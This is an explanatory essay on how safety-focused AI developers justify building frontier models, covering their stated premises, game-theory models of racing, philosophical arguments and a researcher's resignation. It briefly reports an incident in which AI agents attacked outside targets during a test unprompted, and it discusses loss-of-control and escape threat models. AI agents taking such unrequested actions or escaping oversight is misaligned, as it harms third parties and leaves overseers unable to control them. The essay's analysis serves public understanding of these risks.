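# How safety-focused AI developers justify joining the race and releasing risky models

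## The developers, the race and the argument in outline

Safety-focused AI developers are companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and say that reducing catastrophic risk is a main reason they exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for having such a company at the greatest length, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence have each made parts of the argument. The argument is that somebody will build the technology anyway, that having a careful company among the leaders makes the outcome safer, and that staying among the leaders means training and selling models that carry some of the risk the founders set out to reduce.

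Safety-focused developers appear to contradict themselves by building technology they describe as dangerous. In May 2023 the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written about AI's impact in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that "we aren't confident it will go well". It said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that competitive races might push companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy ones, with possibly catastrophic results. Anthropic also reported in the essay that it had begun to deploy Claude.

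The warnings grew more urgent in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking for the means to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts backed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called building AI too fast "reckless" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but argued that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. Altman publicly agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*,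 a critical blog post, emphasizes the timing.

### The four developers

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the four developers. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023. Its stated purpose is to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity, but it fits the label "safety-focused developer" least well of the four because it is a division of a much larger company. It had two new models in November 2026, the small Hydrogen and the larger Neon, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Another newsletter writer, Alberto, listed Hassabis among those who backed Amodei's September call in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. However, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the others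 would find it hard to catch up.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to ensure artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most work) benefits everyone. It later added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit's board (Fortune, 2024). Its newest models in late 2026 were GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Zvi, Astra matched Anthropic's best general model on one composite capability index and trailed it by three points on another.

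Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had led the work on GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how much language models gain from being made larger. Anthropic says its purpose is to make AI systems that are reliably safe and to study how to do so. In November 2026 its newest models were Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It listed its shares on 19 November. That autumn METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story.

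Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two co-founders in June 2024. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of tasks. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, it plans to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, and its reported funding has reached $8 billion. In July 2026 it announced a partnership that would increase its computing power tenfold, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026).

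### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and safety frameworks

These AI models get their abilities from training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well on huge quantities of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and "the frontier" also covers the companies that build such models. The frontier moves quickly. Members of Anthropic's founding team had worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its computation, data and size, and Anthropic estimated that the computation used for the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. A company that stops training bigger or better models therefore falls behind the frontier, even though its existing models are as good as ever. Racing here means developing or releasing models faster than a developer would if its competitors were not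 doing the same.

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm as severe as mass death, crippling damage to a society, or people permanently losing control of AI systems. In September, Amodei listed loss of control, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Anthropic illustrated loss of control with chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People overseeing a system much more competent than themselves are in the novice's place, and they may not notice in time if its goals conflict with theirs.

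Amodei also cited an incident from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside targets during a test without being asked to, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

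Developers measure such dangers in two ways. Absolute risk is the chance that a developer's models cause a catastrophe, regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is how much those models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. A model can have high absolute risk but low marginal risk if rivals already sell similar models.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires. The company names a capability in advance, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model crosses the threshold, the policy calls for stronger protections, for instance against theft of the weights or misuse by customers. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,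 Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises it similarly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks.

### Entering, keeping pace and releasing

People who argue about these companies often treat three decisions as one. The first is whether to enter the field by setting out to build advanced AI. The second is whether to keep pace by continuing to train models about as capable as rivals' best, on roughly the same schedule. The third is whether to release a model by letting outsiders use it. A company may release a model in stages, starting with a few vetted users or with some abilities blocked.

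In practice, some developers have joined the race without releasing models right away. FutureSearch (2026) found that Safe Superintelligence put out no model, product or paper in the 29 months to 14 November 2026. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed release by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it did not want to be the one to "kick off a race". ChatGPT came out in the meantime. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

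Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with its Mythos-class models. It had them in February but gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei said in October that the delay probably lost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

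On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a training decision and a release decision, which headline writers tended to conflate. It moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse had improved, while continuing smaller-scale internal research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released three weeks earlier, stayed on the market.

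Developers can also use a model internally between training and release. Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* connects this step with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. That process can speed up even if no one outside the company uses the models.

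A reason for one of these decisions does not necessarily support another. If safety researchers can learn what they need only from very large models, that is a reason to train such models and to found a company that can afford to. It is not a reason to sell them, because the researchers have the same access whether or not customers do. Selling needs a further reason, such as raising revenue to pay for the next training run. Reasons against these decisions also need to be considered separately. The danger that customers will misuse a model weighs against releasing it, but is only a weak reason not to train it. Thieves can steal the weights, and a model can escape its overseers' control, before release, so these dangers weigh against training as well. Accepting that a careful company should exist also leaves open how fast it should go.

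### Five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this developer takes part.
2. A careful developer lowers the total risk, even after any speeding-up it causes.
3. A place at the frontier gives the developer influence over rivals, research and policy.
4. The developer can spend a lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest competitor, on safety.
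5. The developer will stay careful when care is costly.

If premise 1 holds, the developer cannot prevent powerful AI by staying out, so it has to compare a race that includes it with one that does not. Premise 2 is a judgement on that comparison and provides most of the argument for entering. A careful developer is supposed to reduce the risk through its influence and its lead. Only a company in front has a lead, and being in front also gives it more influence, so premises 3 and 4 provide the argument for keeping pace. The whole argument depends on premise 5, because a developer that grows careless under pressure only adds another competitor to the race. None of the five premises alone justifies selling a particular model.

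Anthropic did not assert all five premises from the start. *Core Views*, published in March 2023, mainly describes a research programme and only outlines some of the premises. Amodei (2026) sets them out more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November.

On premise 1, Anthropic argued in its 2023 text that rapid progress "will probably continue" because computation keeps growing and performance improves with it. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. It said that it might prefer a transition spread over centuries, but had to prepare for the outcome it expected. The text implies more than states that others would build the technology without Anthropic. The plainest wording of this is second-hand. A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quoted a passage as Anthropic's own, in which the company says it is making "a calculated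 bet" that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch, use every interface open to a person working remotely, and carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks. In November 2026 he wrote of "a sizable number of actors" able to build it and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Premise 1 includes only the claim that a pause is infeasible. The claim that it is undesirable concerns what the world would lose by pausing, and a person could hold either claim without the other. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks Amodei to say whether he would still oppose a pause that bound every relevant party.

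In 2023, Anthropic treated premise 2 as a "difficult trade-off" that it still had to manage. It wrote that safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. As one precaution, it generally did not publish work on raising capabilities. In a later essay, Amodei states the premise outright, arguing that if Anthropic is in the field and run on his principles, AI as a whole could be less dangerous than without it. He concedes in the same essay that being ahead accelerates the field.

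Premise 3 concerns influence, which in *Core Views* meant mostly research. Anthropic argued there that the most serious problems might arise only in near-human-level systems and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also wanted to see how those methods change as models grow, and expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence would have to come from large models. Little of this concerned rivals. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, the software designer Matuschak complained that he could find no account of how the company's actions would affect other laboratories.

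By 2026 the argument centred on rivals. Amodei's "race to the top" is competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. In his account, rivals adopt the company's published techniques and compete with it for staff who care about responsible practice, and its risk analyses improve public oversight. He thinks the effect is stronger when the company is ahead of its rivals, but still present when it isn't.

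*Core Views* contains no argument from a lead. The closest it comes to premise 4 is a scenario where safety proves nearly unsolvable and the right course may be to halt AI progress while research catches up. In the November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His most recent example is the pretraining delay. WPXI reported that he called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

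The 2023 essay supports premise 5 with statements of what Anthropic intended to do. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. If safety proved hard but achievable, it would find and spread safe ways to train models. If safety proved out of reach, it would gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. Anthropic said it should act as though the worst case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. Matuschak objected that the essay did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders or staff, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate.

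Amodei's answer in 2026 rests partly on Anthropic's record and partly on a promise. He believes that AI can be built safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi could find no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this, or of how Anthropic would recognise that it was wrong and then act on it. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026, as quoted by Tech Trenches, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

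## "Someone else will build it anyway"

The argument that someone else will build powerful AI anyway combines a forecast and a moral claim. The forecast is that others will go ahead if this developer stays out. The moral claim is that building what others would otherwise have built is not wrong, or is at least less wrong. Either can be true without the other, so a person can be sure that powerful AI is coming and still think it wrong to help build it, or accept the moral claim but doubt the forecast.

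### Whether, when and by whom

"AI will be built" is true whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2060, so it isn't enough to justify joining the race. A developer also needs to believe that if it stayed out, AI would arrive about as soon and somebody less careful would build it. Timing matters a lot to developers who admit that they don't yet know how to make powerful AI safe, because an extra ten years of research would help them even if powerful AI were certain to arrive eventually.

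Nobody can rerun history without a given company, so the evidence on timing is indirect. Critics on AI safety forums point out how few researchers made the key advances. They cite Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model when few others thought the approach promising. They also cite o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. Researchers elsewhere had been trying similar methods, but the critics say that other companies put large resources into them only after OpenAI had shown that they worked. One commenter guessed, without a formal model, that powerful AI would come five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped.

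In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as capable as o1. Followers can evidently catch up within months once they know that a method works. This supports the forecast that others will build the technology anyway if a developer leaves the race today. The support is weaker for a developer that was deciding whether to join before anyone had shown that the method worked.

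Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within months, which also supports the forecast that someone else will go ahead. However, OpenAI's founders had themselves entered the field because they expected somebody else to build AI.

### How each founder applied the claim to the last

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI opened that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

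In the email, Altman went straight from whether anyone could stop AI to who should build it first, without asking whether a second well-funded laboratory would make AI arrive sooner. Later emails from the same litigation show the founders treating Google's DeepMind as a rival to beat. In February 2016, Musk wanted to pay researchers more because he thought OpenAI would otherwise "get whipped by Deepmind". In September 2017, less than two years after the founding, Ilya Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear of Demis Hassabis creating a dictatorship with AI. They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator.

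They were probably right that Google would have built such systems without them. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not offer it to the public. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared that November. A few months later, Google merged its two AI laboratories. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, said of Google in a February 2023 interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". OpenAI's entry therefore seems to have led Google to sell the technology sooner and compete harder, but to have had much less effect on whether Google had it.

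Anthropic's founders had better grounds for their forecast about OpenAI than OpenAI's founders had for theirs about Google, since Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. OpenAI carried on without them, using work that several of them had developed, including GPT-3 and the scaling laws. They had therefore done much to make their own forecast come true before they left.

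Musk used this reasoning again in July 2023, when he launched xAI. He said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. Four months earlier, he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. He founded xAI as a counterweight to OpenAI, which he had helped found as a counterweight to Google. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence the following year.

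These founders may all have been sincere, and each may have judged the other companies correctly. But each new company hired experienced people from an older one, raised its own money and gave the existing companies another rival. The forecast that someone else would build it anyway was more certain in 2024 than in 2015 partly because these founders had acted on it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks the same thing has happened with recursive self-improvement. He said that Anthropic's leaders largely set off the latest race because they believed it was inevitable, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cited Business Insider. He added that OpenAI had to drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator, because Anthropic was pushing so hard. Coxon had worked at both companies within the past year, but this is one person's reading,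 and OpenAI could have had other reasons to drop Sora.

### China

American developers now make the claim mostly about China. Huamani, writing for the Associated Press, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as each aiming to outpace Chinese AI companies in a race the Trump administration is keen to win. The forecast that someone else will build it is hard to dispute in China's case. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and no American start-up could have stopped it by staying out of the field.

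American and British work did affect how urgently China pursued it. Two months before the plan came out, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If the accusation is right, selling access to Claude helps the competitors whose progress is one of the reasons for building it.

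Beliefs about a rival can also be wrong. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China inside Anthropic, which could help to justify pushing ahead. The best-known case of such an error is the Manhattan Project, which was Altman's model in 2015. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, and he resigned, as he described in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). Hardly anyone else left. By then the project had acquired other purposes, and spies at Los Alamos were passing its designs to the Soviet Union. Some country other than Germany would probably have built a nuclear weapon eventually, because the basic physics had been public since 1939.

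### Inevitable for one company, avoidable for all

Suppose five companies can each build a dangerous system, and each says the other four would continue if it stopped. Even if all five are right, an agreement to stop together might prevent what no company could prevent alone. How hard that agreement would be to reach depends on what each company would do if it could trust the others.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two standard models for this. In the table below, companies A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers are A's and then B's rankings of each outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

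| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Assurance game (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, company A does better by racing whether or not company B does. If B holds back, racing gives A a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if B races, it gives A 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a company that was certain its rival would hold back would still race. Both will hold back only if something changes the payoffs, such as a law that penalizes racing.

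In the assurance game, each company prefers joint restraint even to winning the race alone, perhaps because it fears that even the winner would lose control of its system. A then does best by doing whatever B does. Joint racing and joint restraint are both stable, because neither company gains by switching alone. To hold back, each company needs only good reason to believe that the other will too, so inspections and reliable information might be enough.

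We can calculate how much A needs to trust B by treating the ranks as amounts. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If A thinks that joint restraint is worth 10 instead of 4, because it would avoid a serious chance of extinction, the threshold falls to one eighth. If instead A thinks that a reckless rival racing alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. Two companies that fear AI equally can therefore disagree about holding back because one trusts its rival more.

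Collective restraint becomes less likely as more companies enter the field. If restraint works only when every company takes part, and each of four rivals has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do so is about 41 per cent. Each founder who entered the field to guard against the others also added another company that would have to agree.

The heads of the companies talk as if they were in an assurance game. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within days of Coxon's resignation, the leaders of rival laboratories agreed that it was time to slow down. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too, hoping that others would slow first. Altman's promise to follow Amodei in letting independent evaluators work inside the company is better evidence, because evaluators could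 make it harder to break an agreement in secret.

The US and Chinese governments sound different. Alberto reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development. Some of these actors may prefer a race over joint restraint because they think the danger is exaggerated. If so, they would consider themselves worse off under an agreement, and neither model in the table would describe them. Others would have to persuade, pay or compel them to accept an agreement.

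According to ifeng, Coxon also said that Anthropic's leaders distrust both governments too much to believe negotiation is possible. In an assurance game, that belief can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects no agreement will race, and rivals that see it racing may race too. But the leaders could be right about the governments, in which case it would be a mistake to hold back in the hope of a treaty.

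### George the chemist

Philosophers were arguing about the moral half of the claim long before AI companies existed. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Smart defended utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, and Williams used the example to attack it.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work to support them, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot take it because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the post will go to another young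 chemist, who has no scruples and would push the research along with more zeal. The colleague is making the offer partly out of alarm about this man.

A utilitarian should tell George to accept the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he saw the ease with which utilitarians reach it as a further sign of trouble with their theory. Under utilitarianism, a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams held instead that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make up his life. Williams thought that asking him to drop it whenever someone else's plans change the utilitarian calculation was an attack on his integrity.

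The case shows that an action can remain objectionable even when refusing it would make the outcome worse, but not that George must refuse whatever the stakes. Williams discussed it alongside a second case, in which a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and he thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. A defender of Anthropic could say that its situation, with everyone's lives possibly at stake, is closer to Jim's than to George's.

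George's position also differs from that of an AI company. He would take an existing job that only one person will fill, which keeps the zealot out. Starting a new AI company doesn't stop others from doing the work, as Google continued after OpenAI opened and OpenAI continued after Anthropic opened. George would also help by working slowly, whereas a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to work about as fast as its rivals. Altman's 2015 proposal is more like George founding a second weapons laboratory because he distrusted the first.

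The two cases also differ greatly in scale. George would be one junior chemist whom rivals would barely notice, while a frontier AI company influences investment, wages and government policy, and its own models could cause the catastrophe. The people who bear the risk haven't agreed to it in either case. But if the colleague is right, George makes potential victims safer by taking the job and exposes them to no new danger, so they might approve. An AI company asks the public to accept a new source of danger in return for less danger from others, and its owners profit from the exchange. George's situation is closer to that of an individual researcher deciding whether to take a job that an AI company will fill anyway.

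### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He was more sympathetic than Williams to judging acts by their consequences, so he could not simply say that George should avoid taking part in wrongdoing. He distinguished the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter from the excuse that someone else would do the same thing.

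Glover answered the first with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes the bowl of one of its hundred villagers. Some of the bandits later have doubts, so on the next raid, when each bowl holds a hundred beans, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim that he has harmed nobody perceptibly, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a small share in a harm counts even when nobody could detect it alone, and that if a hundred people together cause a harm, each is answerable for a hundredth of it.

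Several companies that each add a little speed and pressure to the race are in much the same position as the bandits. Each can say that the race would hardly change if it left, but their contributions together make up the whole race. A safety-focused developer is less able than most to use this excuse. It joins because it expects to have a large influence on the outcome, so it can hardly claim that its effect on the speed of the race is too small to count.

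The excuse that someone else would do it is harder to dismiss. If another person really would do exactly the same thing, refusing prevents no harm, and someone who judges by consequences alone has lost the most obvious reason to refuse. Glover replied that people who use the excuse tend to forget the side effects. Taking part encourages others to take part, refusing can encourage others to refuse, and one refusal sometimes starts a spiral that no single person could have predicted. He also considered a rule he drew from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. He saw its appeal but did not accept it as a reason independent of consequences.

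One chemist's side effects may be slight, but a company's are a large part of its impact, since its funding attracts other investors and its products prompt rivals to respond. Critics on the forums argue that stopping would also have a large effect. If Anthropic closed a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars because it feared extinction, they say, the public and the staff of other companies would take the danger far more seriously. No company has done anything like this, so both that prediction and the opposite one, that other companies would carry on undisturbed, are speculation.

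### Carlsmith and the critics

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about the risk that AI systems will seek power, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025) concedes unusually much for a defence of such a choice. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that Anthropic itself might play an important part in such a catastrophe, and that neither it nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on every living person, and that he supported efforts to prevent any from being in that position.

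He went because he thought he could do good there in the world as it is. His position is coherent if what the rules should be is a separate question from what one person should do before they exist. People often separate the two. Someone can want their country to abolish nuclear weapons by treaty and still oppose giving them up alone, or campaign for higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money. But the position requires him to keep supporting the rule that would stop his employer. It is also a weaker defence of Anthropic than of him, because he took a job in an organisation that already existed, as George would have done, while Anthropic's founders created the organisation.

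Forum critics reject the separation, at least when the risk is extinction. They think it is wrong to impose some risks even if someone else would impose them anyway. One critic argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, that does not entitle anyone to make an attempt on his life that is slightly less likely to succeed, and that it would also be wrong to found a third genocidal party, with wiser leaders, in a country that already has two. The same critic compared the developers to a general who declares that war is inevitable and that the only question is how quickly it ends, and who will therefore never hold himself responsible for starting one.

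The critics accept that consequences matter. They think people follow rules against killing and lying because people are bad at predicting consequences, especially when they have a motive to find an exception. On that view, very high stakes are a reason to follow the rule more strictly. One forum essay would forbid anyone to build a system with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Because this limit is on absolute risk, it would stay the same however reckless competitors were.

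A defender in the same discussion replied that Bob lives if nobody attacks him, whereas another company may still kill everyone if Anthropic withdraws, which the comparison with murder leaves out. Surgeons perform dangerous operations on patients who would otherwise die, and the defender thought that reducing a person's overall chance of death could be right even if it meant adding a new danger. He accepted that if only one company could cause extinction, that company would be reckless to continue, because it could eliminate the risk by stopping. No company now has that option. He proposed a narrow exception for cases where there is a realistic chance that the disaster happens anyway and the person acting believes they are lowering that chance, even after allowing for their own bias and overconfidence.

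The critic answered that surgeons ask for consent first, and that a surgeon who cut open an unwilling stranger would be guilty of a crime even if the odds favoured the operation. The critic seems to have the stronger argument on consent, though vaccination programmes and nuclear deterrence, which the defender also raised, impose some risk on people who never agreed to it. Elected governments usually decide on those, as Carlsmith concedes in the remark about private companies. The two sides disagree less about the exception itself than they seem to. A founder would have to show that disaster was likely without the company, that the company lowered the risk, and that the founder's judgement on both points did not come from ambition. The critics mainly object that founders decide for themselves whether they have met these conditions.

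### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon, who was 27, brought this dispute to a very large audience on 8 September 2026, when he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his charge that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI did not grasp what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic did, but that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes him.

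Coxon had heard this argument at work, and he objected both to the forecast that someone else would build the technology and to its use as an excuse. He questioned who had the right to decide, calling entry into the race a "hubristic gamble" that should not start from a private company's internal chat. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reports that he thought rushing to solve AI safety should require extraordinary certainty that no better path exists. He believed there might be one. He thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements among American laboratories more feasible, although preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

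According to Caras y Caretas' *Investigador de Anthropic renunció porque la IA “podría matarnos a todos”*, he ended by asking researchers whether they would keep their heads down because "it's going to happen anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. In the later session on X, he said that one should not take part in such a race even if it is inevitable. He attributed the leadership's opposite conclusion to consequentialism, or judging acts by their results. He also thinks that Anthropic's belief in the race helped to cause it, so his case does not depend entirely on the principle that one should stay out of an inevitable race.

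Some details strengthen his testimony and others limit it. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he kept his equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would, because pressure to race forces people to cut corners. AI enthusiasts called his resignation part of a coordinated campaign for regulation, but Coxon said in the Hindustan Times profile that he had decided on his own to leave and asked people in AI safety for advice afterwards. He also said that while at OpenAI he had assumed governments would slow development if necessary.

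Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, answered him publicly. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at the company believe, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from current models low. According to Caras y Caretas, he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than the company had expected.

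Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees the two men as facing the same dilemma. Both think the danger is real, and people in their position believe that if they stop alone, whoever worries least will take the lead. On her reading, Coxon decided that this was not a good enough reason to keep working, and Hubinger decided that it was. Hubinger's words support only part of that reading. Trying one's best describes effort, and a company can try its best at something it should not be doing. His admission also makes the excuse harder to defend. If the careful developer has no plan either, the case for its taking part depends on it being more likely than others to find one, or to stop if it cannot.

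Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but he did not change his position on the main point. He told CNN, in remarks that ifeng also carried, that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up in control of the technology, which would also make things much more likely to go wrong.

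## Whether one more careful competitor lowers the total risk

Unless Anthropic's participation makes the race safer (premise 2), Amodei's worry about the wrong people controlling AI isn't a reason for the company to compete. Being more careful than its rivals doesn't establish that premise, because a careful company can still make the others hurry.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose several developers are trying to build powerful AI. The total risk is the sum, over all of them, of the chance that each is first times the chance that its system causes a catastrophe:

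*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *p* is a developer's chance of being first, and *r* is the chance that its system causes a catastrophe if it is first. The developers' chances of being first add up to 1.

In an online debate about Anthropic, one participant imagined an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15 per cent if Anthropic builds powerful AI and 30 per cent if another company does. These figures are illustrative. If Anthropic stays out, the total risk is 30 per cent. If it joins and has a one-in-four chance of being first, the total is 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%. Anthropic's entry removes only an eighth of the total risk, even though its system is half as dangerous as anyone else's, because another company still has a three-in-four chance of being first.

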